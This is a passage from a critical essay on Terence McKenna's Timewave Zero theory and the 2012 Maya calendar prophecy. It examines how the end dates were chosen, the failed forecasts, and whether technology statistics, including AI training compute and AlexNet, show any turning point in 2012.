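| 384 × 64 = 24,576 | 67.3 | 8 September 1945 |
| 24,576 × 64 = 1,572,864 | 4,306 | About 2300 BC |

All the cycles end together, so each interval between their starting points is 1/64 as long as the one before (q = 1/64). To get a date from this series, McKenna had to fix one point in it. He looked for a mid-twentieth-century event so novel that it must have opened the 67-year cycle, and chose the bombing of Hiroshima. Counting 24,576 days from 6 August 1945 gives 18 November 2012.

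Accounts of the exact day differ slightly. In a talk in April 1985, McKenna put his date 34 days before the winter solstice, which would be 17 November. In a later article about the dispute, Watkins (2010) recalls McKenna telling him it was 16 November, McKenna's birthday.

He then moved the date to the solstice, when a cycle of the Maya Long Count, a running count of days, ended. In his 1987 article, he wrote that he had chosen 22 December 2012 because it gave the "best fit" with history, and had learned only later, "to my amazement", that the Maya cycle ended on the same date. But in the 1985 talk he already knew the Maya date and said that his own was different.

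The 1975 edition of *The Invisible Landscape*, the book in which the brothers introduced the theory, gave the end of the cycle only as "around the year 2012", as quoted in Meyer's *Terence McKenna's Timewave Zero Theory*. Whitesides and Hoopes found that the 1994 edition changed mentions of 2012 to "December 22, 2012" and gave the Maya calendar a larger role. By then, Meyer's software had used 21 December as its default for four years because the solstice of 2012 fell on that day, as he explains in *History of the Timewave Zero Software* (1999).

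### What the date assumes

Meyer finds four assumptions behind the choice and thinks none of them is well justified:

1. Every cycle begins and ends at a time of great novelty.
2. The zero date falls early in the twenty-first century.
3. The bombing of Hiroshima was the most novel event of the mid-twentieth century.
4. The end of the Maya cycle is a better zero date than the one this reasoning produces.

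The end date depends heavily on the third assumption. Any event between 1935 and 1965 could have served as the starting point, which would put the end anywhere from 2002 to 2033. Meyer suggests the assassination of John F. Kennedy in November 1963, which would put it in March 2031.

Meyer checked the first assumption against the curve and found it false. Wherever a user puts the zero date, the curve is nearly flat before the point 24,576 days earlier and climbs after it, toward habit, rather than falling steeply. This happens because the list of 384 numbers starts over at that point. The days are counted backward from the zero date, so the zeros that open the list fall just before that point and the higher numbers that close it fall just after.

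If the timewave ends on 18 November 2012, the bombing of Hiroshima falls at the start of a retreat from novelty. Moving the end date to 21 December shifts the whole curve 33 days later and puts the bombing in a flat stretch. McKenna chose Hiroshima for its exceptional novelty, but his curve doesn't show exceptional novelty there with either end date.

### Matching periods 64 times apart

McKenna's main evidence was the fit between the curve and history. He argued that steep falls in the curve coincided with times of great change, and that periods in resonance resembled each other. Anyone can check the second claim by comparing an ancient date with its later partner. If the ancient date is N years before the end of the curve, its partner is N/64 years before the end.

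The middle of 500 BC came about 2,511.5 years before 21 December 2012. Dividing by 64 gives 39.2 years, and counting back that far from the same date gives late September 1973. Each ancient year corresponds to 5.7 days of modern time, so the ten years from 500 to 490 BC correspond to the eight weeks ending 20 November 1973.

In 499 BC the Greek cities of Ionia revolted against Persia, and in 490 BC the Athenians defeated a Persian army at Marathon. In October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, and Arab oil producers cut off exports to Israel's allies. A believer in the timewave could see a match between the two periods, since both had a war in or near the eastern Mediterranean and a challenge to a great power.

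But the curve pairs the embargo of 17 October 1973 with 496 BC, an unremarkable year in the middle of the revolt. If the curve had ended on 18 November 2012, as McKenna first calculated, it would pair the embargo with 490 BC, the year of Marathon. Moving the end date by 33 days moves the matching ancient date by 5.7 years. Either end date links the embargo to a known event, the revolt or Marathon, so a match this loose can't help anyone choose between them.

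The same check works on the graphs McKenna published in 1987. One pair compares the period from October 1986 to December 1990 with AD 340 to 609. McKenna marked the American presidential election of November 1988 on the first graph and the final collapse of the Roman Empire, which he dated to 475, on the second. Another pair compares the years 1321 to 1860 with part of the Stone Age. The table lists each modern event with the ancient date the arithmetic gives for it and the closest ancient event McKenna marked.

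| Modern event | Partner, by the arithmetic | Closest event McKenna marked |
|---|---|---|
| Black Death, 1348 | 40,500 BC | Flowering of the Neanderthals, 40,000 BC |
| Printing, 1445 | 34,300 BC | Bone and antler tools, 33,000 BC |
| Italian Renaissance, 1500 | 30,800 BC | *Homo sapiens* becomes dominant, 32,000 BC |
| European Enlightenment, 1760 | 14,100 BC | "Artistic explosion", 14,000 BC |
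| US election, November 1988 | AD 469 | Collapse of the Roman Empire, AD 475 |

The dates line up fairly well for the Stone Age, but a thousand years there correspond to only sixteen years in modern times, and archaeologists rarely know when a culture "flowered" to within a thousand years. The likeness between the events is harder to see. For example, the worst plague in European history is paired with the best days of the Neanderthals. McKenna also marked the first music, in about 25,000 BC, but marked nothing at the corresponding modern date, 1591.

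The Roman match is off by about six years. It would have been almost exact with the zero date of 18 November, so the pairing may predate the move to 21 December. The close fit with the November date might also be a coincidence.

Popular accounts sometimes got the cycles wrong. In *Cosmic Trigger* (1977), Wilson listed cycles of 4,300 years, 384 years, 67 years, 384 days and 6 days, in a passage that Whitesides and Hoopes quote. The 384-year cycle does not belong in the series, because dividing 4,306 years by 64 gives 67 years. Perhaps the 384-day cycle was listed twice, once mistakenly in years.

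### How could a match fail?

Testing a theory requires a prediction written down before the event, with a date and a description clear enough to be proved wrong. McKenna avoided giving such a description, saying in 1983 that the curve "only defines the level of novelty that must be fulfilled by whatever happens". Without a measure of novelty, nobody can show that a day fell short of the level the curve gave it. In *The Watkins Objection is Not Fatal*, Meyer sees some merit in the charge that the theory is vague and untestable.

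One follower attempted a real forecast. *The "Battle of Hastings" Timewave Zero Resonance*, an article on Meyer's website, used a second kind of resonance, in which similar stretches of the curve lie a fixed number of days apart. It matched the Battle of Hastings, on 14 October 1066, with 25 October 2008, and predicted a similar event of comparable novelty, probably military, in the last three weeks of October 2008.

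The article also said in advance that if no war came, supporters could instead claim the war between Russia and Georgia, which had begun on 7 August. That was 79 days too early, but 79 days is only 0.64 percent of 12,288, the number of days between successive resonances of this kind. By that standard, a prediction could miss by eleven weeks and still count. An addition to the article proposed the global financial crisis, which it admitted the original had not foreseen. The crisis began a month before the relevant fall in the curve. Because it was not a battle, the addition compares international bankers to an invading army.

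The author acknowledged these problems and doubted that such claims were rigorous enough for science. The forecast failed, since no battle like Hastings took place in late October 2008. A search this flexible would probably have found something in almost any year.

Meyer once ran the reasoning the other way. If two events are true resonances, their dates determine the end of the curve:

z = (64d₂ − d₁)/63

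where d₁ and d₂ are the day numbers of the earlier and later events and z is that of the zero date. He tried the assassinations of Julius Caesar and Kennedy, which seemed to him alike in motive, surprise and consequences. The formula put the end of history on 28 September 1995. As that day had passed long before, he "reluctantly" concluded that the two murders were not resonances after all. A striking likeness between events counted as evidence only if it led to an acceptable date.

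McKenna compared the timewave with history himself, and he knew where he wanted the curve to fall. In a fairer test, historians who had never seen the timewave would rate a few hundred periods for novelty. Someone else would then compare their ratings with the curve, first with its end date set at 2012 and then with many end dates chosen at random. If 2012 didn't fit clearly better than the random dates, the matches would not be evidence for 2012.

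### The unexplained half twist

Watkins had admired McKenna's work and offered him mathematical help. He expected McKenna to have calculated the date, and was disappointed to learn that McKenna had slid the curve along the calendar until it seemed to fit. Then he found a footnote in the software manual describing a step, missing from McKenna's published explanation, that reverses the sign of half the slope differences before they are combined. Meyer had called this step "the mysterious 'half twist'" and written that the reason for it was not well understood.

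The half twist changes the results. At position 34, the three slope terms are 2, 18 and 6, which add up to 26. The half twist turns the 2 into −2, which lowers the sum to 22. The part that depends on the gaps is 17 in both cases, so the total is 39 with the half twist and 43 without it.

McKenna couldn't remember why the step was there, but suggested that it preserved a geometric property of the original figure. Watkins showed that it destroys that property. The signs flip at fixed positions along the list, every 32 places for the smallest copies, so two places where the lines have exactly the same shape can get different numbers. A number therefore no longer measures anything about the figure at that point.

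Watkins and McKenna discussed the objection in early 1996 at Palenque, a Maya site in Mexico. According to Watkins, McKenna eventually admitted that the theory seemed to have "no basis in rational thought". After returning home to Hawaii, McKenna posted an account of the objection. Watkins found this account unsatisfactory, and McKenna soon replaced it with one by Watkins. In *Watkins Answered*, McKenna set out to defend the original way of assigning the numbers.

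He also found a physicist, John Sheliak, to rework the construction without the half twist, and presented the result as an improvement. By 1998 Meyer's software offered four lists of 384 numbers. Meyer's *The Four Number Sets* names them Kelley (the original), Watkins (the original without the half twist), Sheliak and Huang Ti. The last two are unrelated to the others.

Nobody knows who introduced the half twist. While a student at Berkeley, McKenna had employed two programmers, Royce Kelley and Leon Taylor, and Meyer thinks one of them may have misunderstood McKenna's instructions. Watkins suspected that McKenna had adjusted the numbers until the curve suited his view of history. Neither Meyer nor Watkins has direct evidence.

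Meyer responds that the objection concerns only one list of numbers. The timewave is a well-defined function with or without the half twist, so one can remove the twist and see whether the new curve fits history at least as well. If it does, Watkins has improved the theory.

He is right about the mathematics, but his proposal weakens the historical evidence. Meyer says the two curves are quite similar. If both fit, the matches are too loose to show which curve is correct. Watkins, however, reports that McKenna looked at the curve without the half twist and agreed it did not seem to follow novelty. If so, twenty years of matches had depended on a step that nobody could explain.

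### Did McKenna believe it?

McKenna made conflicting statements about whether he still believed the theory. In March 1999, three years after the meeting at Palenque, a caller to a radio programme asked whether he still held to 2012, and he said yes. Whitesides and Hoopes cite this answer against the historian Wouter Hanegraaff, who had praised McKenna for giving up the theory.

Two months later, the science writer John Horgan had lunch with McKenna in New York. McKenna had told an audience the night before that something apocalyptic would happen on 21 December 2012. When Horgan asked whether he really thought so, McKenna hesitated and said "No." He said he had made one mathematical model of novelty, and "it's a weak case, because history is not a mathematically defined entity". He called the theory a trillion-to-one shot. Scientific American's *Was Psychedelic Guru Terence McKenna Goofing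 About 2012 Prophecy?* (2012) reprints Horgan's account.

He was just as vague about what would happen. The possibilities he mentioned to Horgan included a truly intelligent computer, a time machine, an alien spaceship and an asteroid. An intelligent computer would have made his date a forecast of the singularity in Vinge's sense, but he didn't commit to it. IEET's *An Insufficiently Advanced Technology For McKenna's Magical 2012* doubts that he would have expected the change to arrive on time, given how little of the necessary technology existed.

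Horgan thought McKenna was not entirely serious about his prophecies, and St John suggests that the timewave may have been one of the century's most obsessive jokes. Watkins remembers asking McKenna why he had gone back to promoting the theory. McKenna answered that it was worth spreading even if it was false, because people who expected a great change in 2012 might help to bring one about. Watkins thought this was irresponsible at the time, but by 2010 he conceded that McKenna might have had a point.

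### A new date in 2018

McKenna died in April 2000. Wilson made the clearest forecast in his name, that the last 384 days would bring more transformation than all the earlier cycles. Those days ran from December 2011 to December 2012, and no such transformation happened.

In January 2014 Meyer proposed another zero date. He dropped Hiroshima and the 67-year cycle, and assumed instead that a great event marks the top of a steep fall in the curve. For the event he took the attacks of 11 September 2001, which he considered the most novel in living memory. In the last twenty years of the curve, the three deepest falls begin 6,144, 3,136 and 1,536 days before the end. Counted from the attacks, these give three possible zero dates:

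- 8 July 2018
- 13 April 2010
- 25 November 2005

Two of the possible dates had already passed, so Meyer chose 8 July 2018, although nothing in the curve favored the fall that gave this date. He had also tried matching the oil embargo of 1973 to another steep fall, 16,384 days before the end, which gave 26 August 2018. Using President Nixon's decision to end the dollar's link to gold in 1971 gave 23 June 2016.

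Meyer cited a "very clear correspondence" with the oil embargo as support for a zero date in July 2018. With that date, the steep fall begins on 29 August 1973, seven weeks before the embargo.

The new date also matched every ancient event with a different modern period. The years 500 to 490 BC, which had corresponded to the autumn of 1973, now corresponded to the weeks from early March to early May 1979. Those weeks included the peace treaty between Egypt and Israel, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the election of Margaret Thatcher, so they offer at least as much material for parallels as the autumn of 1973.

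After 8 July 2018 passed, Meyer wrote that this date "also proved to be false" and that there seemed to be no evidence for any particular zero date. He concluded that without a zero date, the theory could neither explain nor predict anything.

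## The Maya calendar and other arguments for 2012

McKenna moved the end of the timewave to 21 December 2012 to match the end of a Maya calendar cycle. That calendar counts days at an even pace, so it does not support the idea that change speeds up. Modern writers added that idea, along with most of the prophecy.

### How the Long Count works

The Long Count is a running total of days from a fixed starting point. The Maya wrote it in five units:

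- 1 k'in = 1 day
- 1 uinal = 20 days
- 1 tun = 18 uinals = 360 days
- 1 katun = 20 tuns = 7,200 days
- 1 baktun = 20 katuns = 144,000 days

Thirteen baktuns are 1,872,000 days, or about 5,125 years. Scholars write the end of this period as 13.0.0.0.0, with one number for each unit. The starting day, in August 3114 BC, is also written 13.0.0.0.0, because the Maya believed that an earlier period of 13 baktuns had ended that day.

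Archaeologists convert a Long Count date to the modern calendar by adding a constant to its count of days. The result is a Julian day number, part of a continuous count of days that astronomers use. The usual constant is 584,283, called the GMT constant after Joseph Goodman, Juan Martínez Hernández and J. Eric S. Thompson, who worked it out. For the end of the thirteenth baktun, 584,283 + 1,872,000 = 2,456,283, which is 21 December 2012. Floyd Lounsbury, a specialist in Maya writing, preferred a constant two days larger. That moves the start of the cycle from 11 to 13 August 3114 BC and the end to 23 December 2012, so it no longer ends on the winter solstice.

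Scholars derived the constant from documents that Maya authors wrote in the Latin alphabet after the Spanish conquest, and from astronomical records such as the table of Venus's movements in the Dresden Codex, a Maya book. In 2010 Gerardo Aldana, who studies Maya astronomy, argued that this evidence was much weaker than most of his colleagues believed. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Research by UCSB Scholar Questions Accuracy of Maya Calendar Correlation*, he found that Lounsbury's work on the Venus table did not prove the constant, and that the other evidence was even less persuasive. He thought the constant could be off by 50 to 100 years or more, but proposed no replacement. An error of 50 to 100 years would put the end of the cycle between 1912 and 1962 or between 2062 and 2112.

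In 2013 Douglas Kennett and colleagues tested the match by radiocarbon-dating a carved wooden beam from the Maya city of Tikal. Their result agreed with the GMT constant, so 2012 is probably the right year.

### What the Maya wrote about the date

In early 2012, Whitesides and Hoopes knew of only one ancient inscription that mentions the date. It is on Monument 6 from Tortuguero in southern Mexico, carved around AD 670, and damage has destroyed key verbs. David Stuart, an expert on Maya writing, tentatively translated it to mean that the thirteenth baktun will end, something will occur, and a god or gods called Bolon Yookte' will descend. Two other specialists, Sven Gronemeyer and Barbara MacLeod, thought it described a ceremony for dressing and displaying a figure of a god. Neither version mentions the destruction of the world.

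Stuart and his colleague Stephen Houston later concluded that the passage might contain no prophecy. National Geographic (2011) reports that they thought the scribe mentioned the distant date only to add importance to the monument's dedication.

Callaway (2011), in *Cosmogony and prophecy*, takes the inscription more seriously as a forecast and argues that the events it foretells parallel those of the first day of the era, in 3114 BC. Maya texts assign at least fifteen mythical events to that day, on which the gods set the world in order. The day was also violent, since a picture in the Dresden Codex shows Bolon Yookte' attacking the god who holds up the sky. If Callaway is right, the Maya expected 2012 to bring a renewal of the world by the gods, not its end.

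Other evidence suggests the Maya expected time to continue. Twenty baktuns make a piktun, which is 2,880,000 days according to a table by FAMSI, a foundation for Mesoamerican studies. The travel blog GloboTreks cites a carving at Palenque with a date one piktun and eight days after the start of the count. That date falls in October 4772, about 2,760 years after the supposed end of the calendar.

In 2012 archaeologists also published calendar calculations from the walls of a chamber at Xultún in Guatemala. doc.surf's *2012 phenomenon*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, quotes one archaeologist's conclusion that the Maya expected the world to be just the same in 7,000 years and "were looking for a guarantee that nothing would change," which is almost the opposite of accelerating change.

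The Maya books that people associate with prophecies of doom date from shortly before the Spanish conquest. According to USC Dornsife's *Disappointed the World Didn’t End?*, the Maya had stopped using the Long Count about 600 years earlier, so those books cannot have been warnings about the end of its cycle.

### How scholars and television created a prophecy

In *A critical history of 2012 mythology*, the anthropologist John Hoopes (2011) argues that the belief was an unintended result of speculation by academic experts, which countercultural writers then reinterpreted.

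This account comes mostly from Whitesides and Hoopes. In 1906 the scholar Ernst Förstemann interpreted the last pages of the Dresden Codex as depicting a flood that destroys the world, but he did not connect it with the end of the thirteenth baktun. Michael Coe made that connection in a 1966 textbook, *The Maya*. The Aztecs believed that four earlier worlds had perished and that earthquakes would destroy the fifth. Coe suggested that each world lasted 13 baktuns and that "Armageddon" would come on the last day of the current one. He miscalculated that day as 24 December 2011.

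Hardly anyone took up the idea for almost a decade, until four books and a television programme appeared in 1975. The programme, *The Outer Space Connection*, repeated Coe's wrong date and proposed it as the day when visitors from space would return to Earth. The novelist Frank Waters combined the same date with astrology in *Mexico Mystique*. The other two authors who wrote about the cycle that year, McKenna and the art historian José Argüelles, gave only the year 2012, which Argüelles mentioned at the end of a long endnote.

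The date 21 December 2012 first appeared in print in 1983, when the archaeologist Robert Sharer extended a conversion table in a standard textbook, *The Ancient Maya*, to the end of the thirteenth baktun. Sharer expected another cycle to follow. McKenna learned of the date, probably from this table, and spoke about it at a meeting in Ojai, California, in April 1985. Argüelles attended the meeting, and within two years he had made the date central to a bestselling book, *The Mayan Factor*.

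McKenna and Argüelles disagreed about what the date meant for technology. McKenna expected inventions to free people from the limits of matter. Argüelles saw technology as a trap and wanted people to dismantle it and return to nature after 2012. Both men could still regard rapid technological progress as a sign that the date was near.

Some authors changed their predictions to fit the newly popular year. In 1994 Bob Frissell told readers that a series of disasters would probably be over by about 2000. The 2002 edition of his book changed the date to 2012. By February 2012, Whitesides and Hoopes had counted more than 2,000 books on the significance of the year, only four of them full studies by academics. The public first heard of the Tortuguero inscription in 2006, so nearly all the main ideas about 2012 came before their authors knew of any Maya text that mentioned the date.

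### Calleman's nine levels

Carl Johan Calleman, a Swedish scientist who turned to writing about the Maya, developed the most detailed theory of acceleration based on their calendar. He assumed that Maya pyramids with nine steps represented nine levels of evolution. In his theory, each level is 20 times shorter than the one before, and all nine end on the same day. In *Ancient Maya's Evolution of Consciousness and Contemporary Systems Thinking*, Lazanski (2009) adds that every level contains the same amount of change, so change happens 20 times faster in each level than in the one before.

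The sixth level is as long as the Long Count cycle, and adjacent levels differ in length by a factor of 20. The table follows Peters's *The Calleman Interpretation of the Mayan Calendar*.

| Level | Length | What develops |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Cellular | 16.4 billion years | First cells |
| 2. Mammalian | 820 million years | First animals |
| 3. Familial | 41 million years | First primates |
| 4. Tribal | 2.05 million years | First humans |
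| 5. Regional | 102,500 years | Spoken language |
| 6. National | 5,125 years, from 3115 BC | Written language and nations |
| 7. Planetary | 256 years, from 1755 | Science and machines |
| 8. Galactic | 12.8 years, from January 1999 | The internet |
| 9. Universal | 234 days, from March 2011 | Unknown |

Calleman ended all the levels on 28 October 2011, 420 days before the usual date. The Maya also named each day in a 260-day ritual calendar, and the thirteenth baktun ends on a day called 4 Ajaw. Calleman thought it should logically end on 13 Ajaw, the last day of the ritual calendar, and attributed the Maya's choice to politics.

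*The Tortuguero Monument 6 and the Mayan end date* (Calleman, 2009) calls the inscription a "perfect verification" of the theory because the name Bolon Yookte' contains the Maya word for nine. But in the translation Calleman quotes, the baktun ends on 4 Ajaw, which contradicts his date.

As with McKenna's factor of 64, the factor of 20 determines only how quickly the cycles shorten, and the author has to choose the end date. The arithmetic also does not explain why there are only nine levels. Further division by 20 would give a tenth level of less than twelve days and an eleventh of about fourteen hours.

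The starting dates are easier to check. The universe is about 13.8 billion years old, according to *How old is the universe?*, so the first level begins 2.6 billion years too early. When Calleman began work in 1993, astronomers' estimates still varied enough to allow 16.4 billion years. He cannot correct the figure without changing the lengths of the other levels. If the first level lasted 13.8 billion years, the sixth would last about 4,300 years and begin around 2300 BC, long after the invention of writing.

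The third level begins 41 million years ago, but the oldest known primate fossils are about 55 million years old. The second level's start date fits the evidence somewhat better. The oldest undisputed animal fossils are less than 600 million years old, but some genetic estimates place the first animals closer to 800 million years ago.

The sixth level fits best, since writing and the first large states appeared in Egypt and Mesopotamia within a few centuries of 3115 BC. Calleman attributes this to a worldwide change in the human mind, yet he accepts that Maya civilisation did not flourish until about 3,000 years later. He explains the delay by saying that people became civilised only where conditions for farming were good.

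Each level has thirteen stages, seven "days" of progress and six "nights" of rest or destruction. With 117 stages in all, many events will fall in a suitable stage by chance. Calleman's most impressive match is the financial crisis of 2008. In Sounds True's *Carl Johan Calleman on shifting through the underworlds*, an interview recorded late that year, he said he had been predicting a major economic crisis in 2008 for at least a decade.

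Calleman was less precise in a 2004 article, which was reposted by the blog that carried his 2009 article. He wrote that the international monetary system might collapse in the fifth "day" of the eighth level, which ended in November 2007. For the fifth "night", which covered most of 2008, he suggested there might be electronic control of everyone's economic dealings and an alliance between the rulers of China and the United States. He correctly expected economic trouble at about that time, but was wrong about what would follow.

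### Russell's stacked S-curves

The British writer Peter Russell drew more directly on the technological singularity. Russell, in *Singularities*, a chapter of the book *Waking Up in Time*, lists turning points from the Big Bang to the Information Revolution. He estimates that each stage took between a quarter and a tenth as long as the one before, and concludes that the intervals are heading toward zero. (He illustrates this with the series 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on, which he says approaches 2. It approaches 1.)

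Russell admits that his choice of stages is somewhat arbitrary but thinks other choices would show the same pattern. The end date, however, changes with the choices made. Suppose the Industrial Revolution began in 1750 and the Information Revolution in 1960. If each later interval is a quarter as long as the one before, the series ends in 2030. If each is a tenth as long, it ended in 1983. A ratio of one-fifth, well within Russell's range, gives 2012.

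He found the same problem when he fitted curves to human progress. He tried many data sets and formulas, and nearly all the curves eventually became vertical, some in the near future and others a century or two later. He also did not know how to score the events, for example whether photocopying mattered as much as the printing press.

Russell's *A Singularity in Time* uses Vinge's and Kurzweil's argument that computers will match the human brain and then design better computers. The earlier chapter has its own version of the "speed explosion" that Chalmers describes, in which the doubling time starts at eighteen months and the whole series of doublings takes three years.

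Russell, much like Kurzweil, answers the objection that growth always levels off with the argument that new S-curves replace old ones. He adds that each S-curve is shorter than the last. Population took thousands of years to reach its turning point, the Industrial Revolution two hundred years, and high-speed internet connections in the United States less than ten. These examples are too different to show a trend, since a single product in one country can saturate its market quickly in any era. If the intervals had fallen from 200 years to ten and kept shrinking at that rate, all later S-curves together would have taken about six months.

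Russell expected a "Wisdom Age" of spiritual awakening to follow the Information Age within years, possibly before any technological singularity. He described McKenna's timewave with interest but did not rely on its date, because almost every prediction for a specific date had failed. His caution was justified, and it means that the passing of 2012 does not count against his view, which allows the singularity to come as much as two centuries later.

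### What people expected, and what Calleman said afterward

A sizeable minority of the public took the date seriously. PBS reported a Reuters poll in which one in seven people worldwide expected the world to end in their lifetime, and 10 percent thought it could happen in 2012, as the Maya calendar supposedly predicted. Since they only said it "could" happen, many of the 10 percent may have thought it possible but unlikely. The poll also does not show how many people shared the hopes of Argüelles, Calleman and Russell, who expected a change in human consciousness rather than the end of the world.

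Argüelles died in 2011, before either date. In June 2011 Calleman still held that 28 October 2011 was more important than December 2012, according to Coast to Coast AM's *Mayan Calendar & Transformation* (2011). In the Sounds True interview, the interviewer asked Calleman how people would know in 2013 that he had been right. He predicted "a much less tense world", with weaker hierarchies and more compassion, although he said the change might take years to settle. He also said the cycles would end.

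In September 2016 Calleman wrote on the website of the author Graham Hancock that the nine waves, as he now called the levels, "are actually still running". He had earlier described October 2011 as the completion of evolution. He now described it as the start of a new "night" in the sixth wave, which would weaken Western power. As evidence he cited the departure of American troops from Iraq six weeks after that date, the British vote to leave the European Union and Donald Trump's candidacy for president. The troops' departure was weak evidence, because the United States and Iraq had agreed in 2008 that they would leave by the end of 2011.

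He had predicted a less tense world, yet he presented a period of political turmoil, nearly the opposite, as confirmation of the same calendar. He dated the article to the 57th "day" of the ninth wave, although the original theory gave that wave only seven "days".

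## What measured rates of progress did before and after 2012

Calleman could fit political events to his calendar after they happened because nobody had agreed in advance what would count as a match. Statistics collected for other purposes are harder to fit this way. If 2012 was a cusp, when accelerating change tips into a wholly different state, some measure of technology should have changed course then.

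### What a cusp would look like

On a logarithmic scale, a cusp would be a lasting bend in the straight line of exponential growth. The simplest formula for a bend is

ln N = a + rt + d × max(0, t − T)

where r is the growth rate before the year T and d is the change in the growth rate after it. A quantity that grew by 4 percent a year before 2012 and 8 percent afterward would be nearly 50 percent larger by 2022 than the old trend would have made it.

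A researcher can test the 2012 date by fitting the formula with T set to 2012 and then to other years, and checking whether 2012 fits clearly better. Faster growth after 2012 is not enough to confirm the date, because growth can speed up without a turning point in that year. On a hyperbola that reaches infinity in 2045, for example, growth averages 2.6 percent a year in the decade before 2012 and 3.6 percent in the decade after.

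### Patents, chips and training compute

A single year of patent data can be misleading. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), a United Nations agency, reported that patent applications worldwide grew by 9.2 percent in 2012, the fastest rise in 18 years. But growth had halved by 2014, and applications fell in 2019. In 2025 they rose 6 percent to a record 3.9 million, according to WIPO (2026). Since 2012, growth has averaged about 4 percent a year, slightly less than between 2000 and 2012.

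Most of that growth came from China. Applicants there filed 1.9 million applications in 2025, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026), compared with about 560,000 in 2012. Applications from the rest of the world rose only from about 1.8 million to 2 million. Inventors who want protection in several countries often file through the Patent Cooperation Treaty, and those filings grew just 0.1 percent a year from 2020 to 2025, according to WIPO's *Patent Cooperation Treaty Yearly Review 2026* (2026). These counts show no sign of a cusp, though they are a poor measure of invention because fees, subsidies and patent law also affect them.

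Growth in processor speed slowed around 2012, whereas the prediction was that change would accelerate. According to Hennessy and Patterson's textbook *Computer Architecture* (sixth edition, 2017), processor performance grew by 52 percent a year from 1986 to 2003, 23 percent from 2003 to 2011, 12 percent from 2011 to 2015 and 3.5 percent after that. The time needed to double performance therefore rose from under two years to about twenty. Engineers could no longer raise clock speeds much without overheating the chips, and adding processor cores helps only with work that a program can divide among them. Graphics chips, which do many calculations at once, kept improving faster than these processors.

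Only the computing power used to train AI systems grew much faster after 2012. Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) estimated in *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* how many calculations it took to train each of 123 notable systems published since 1952. When the data are split at 2012, training compute doubled about every 20 months before that year and every 6 months after it.

| Measure | Earlier growth | Later growth |
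|---|---|---|
| Patent applications, worldwide | 4.5% a year (2000–2012) | 4% a year (2012–2025) |
| Patent applications from outside China | 2.4% a year (2000–2012) | 0.9% a year (2012–2025) |
| Processor performance | 23% a year (2003–2011) | 12% a year (2011–2015) |
| Computing power used to train notable AI systems | 53% a year (1952–2011) | 330% a year (2012–2022) |

Before 2012, training compute grew at about the pace of Moore's law, so developers could train larger systems without spending much more. Afterward, it grew 4.3-fold a year, too fast for better chips alone to explain. If chips gave 1.4 times as much computing for the same money each year, developers had to make up the difference by tripling their spending each year or training for longer.

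### AlexNet and the autumn of 2012

The best case for 2012 as a turning point comes from AI, though people could make it only in hindsight. In the autumn of that year AlexNet, a neural network built by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto, won a contest to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Given five guesses per photograph, AlexNet missed the right answer 15.3 percent of the time, compared with 26.2 percent for the runner-up. Its builders had trained it in less than a week on two graphics cards made for video games. Other researchers quickly adopted the method, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. It later led to the language models of the 2020s.

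AlexNet came less than three months before the end of the timewave, and training compute grew quickly for years afterward. At the rate that Sevilla and colleagues measured, it grew about two-million-fold in ten years, compared with about 64-fold if it had doubled every 20 months.

However, the faster growth probably began before AlexNet. The data show no sudden jump, and the results hardly change if the new era starts in 2010 instead of 2012. Only seven of the systems in the data date from 2010 and 2011, too few to tell which starting year is right. An earlier OpenAI analysis, by Amodei and Hernandez, started its fast trend with AlexNet, which may have made 2012 look more like a boundary than it was.

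Sevilla and colleagues prefer 2010 because of the field's history. Researchers had trained networks of AlexNet's general type on graphics chips since at least 2006. By 2010, one team had built a network with nine hidden layers (Sevilla and colleagues count eight in AlexNet), and neural networks had already beaten older methods at reading handwritten digits. Speech researchers came to favour deep learning between 2009 and early 2012. AlexNet persuaded many people who had not been following this work, so 2012 may be a better date for the shift in researchers' opinion than for the change in the technology itself.

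Another change came in late 2015, when companies began to train some systems with 10 to 100 times the computing power expected from the existing trend. The first was AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program. One could therefore also make a good case for 2015 as the turning point.

Even if the break had come exactly in 2012, it would not confirm the older arguments for that year. Neither the timewave nor the Maya calendar gives any reason to expect progress in neural networks. An intelligent computer was one of several things McKenna thought might arrive, and AlexNet could only label photographs. The timewave ended in December 2012, but almost all the growth in AI came later.

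An important event is also easy to find in any given year. Suppose that ten fields of science and technology each have a breakthrough about once a decade that later looks historic. If the breakthroughs fall at random, about two years in three will contain at least one. Besides AlexNet, 2012 brought the discovery of the Higgs boson, a long-sought particle, and the demonstration that scientists could program the CRISPR system to cut DNA at a chosen place. Someone who believed in the 2012 prediction could have cited any of the three as evidence, but nobody who predicted a cusp had named any of them beforehand.

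### Evidence that progress is slowing

Several researchers have argued that innovation is not accelerating. In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation*, the physicist Jonathan Huebner (2005) took from a published list 7,198 important events in science and technology since the end of the Dark Ages, and divided the number in each year by world population. Huebner then fitted a bell-shaped curve to the results. The curve peaked in 1873 at about 16 innovations a year per billion people. Huebner estimated that by 2004 technology had reached 85 percent of its economic limit, the point beyond which further advances would not be worth their cost.

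The early peak depends on dividing by population. Multiplying Huebner's equation by the number of people alive gives about 22 innovations in 1873, 41 around 1980 and 23 in 2024, so on his curve the total kept rising for a century after the rate per person peaked. The total matters more for accelerating change because everybody can use each new idea, as in Kremer's model. The rate per person is better evidence about how hard inventing has become, although population grew fastest in poor countries where few people had the chance to do research. In *Discussion of Huebner Article*, Modis (2005) treats the decline in the rate per person as a fall in the share of people who produce innovations.

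The list is a weak measure. It includes 37 events from space shuttle missions, for example, each of which counts as much as a fundamental invention. Huebner argued that removing minor improvements would make the recent decline steeper.

He also looked at patents granted to US residents, which do not depend on a historian's judgement. The number per person peaked around 1915 and had halved by 1985, but Reason's *Creative Accounting* notes that it was back to 75 percent of the peak by 1999. In 2012 US residents received about 121,000 patents, about 385 per million people, close to the old record. The rate rose further in the following years, so patents no longer support the bell curve. Changes in what people can patent, such as the inclusion of software, may account for some of the recovery.

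The philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) argued in *Singular Simplicity* that his grandmother, who lived from the 1880s to the 1960s, saw more technological change than he had since his birth in 1956. Electric light, telephones, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and most vaccines arrived in her lifetime. He had mainly seen computers, along with the birth-control pill and a few trips to the Moon that led to little.

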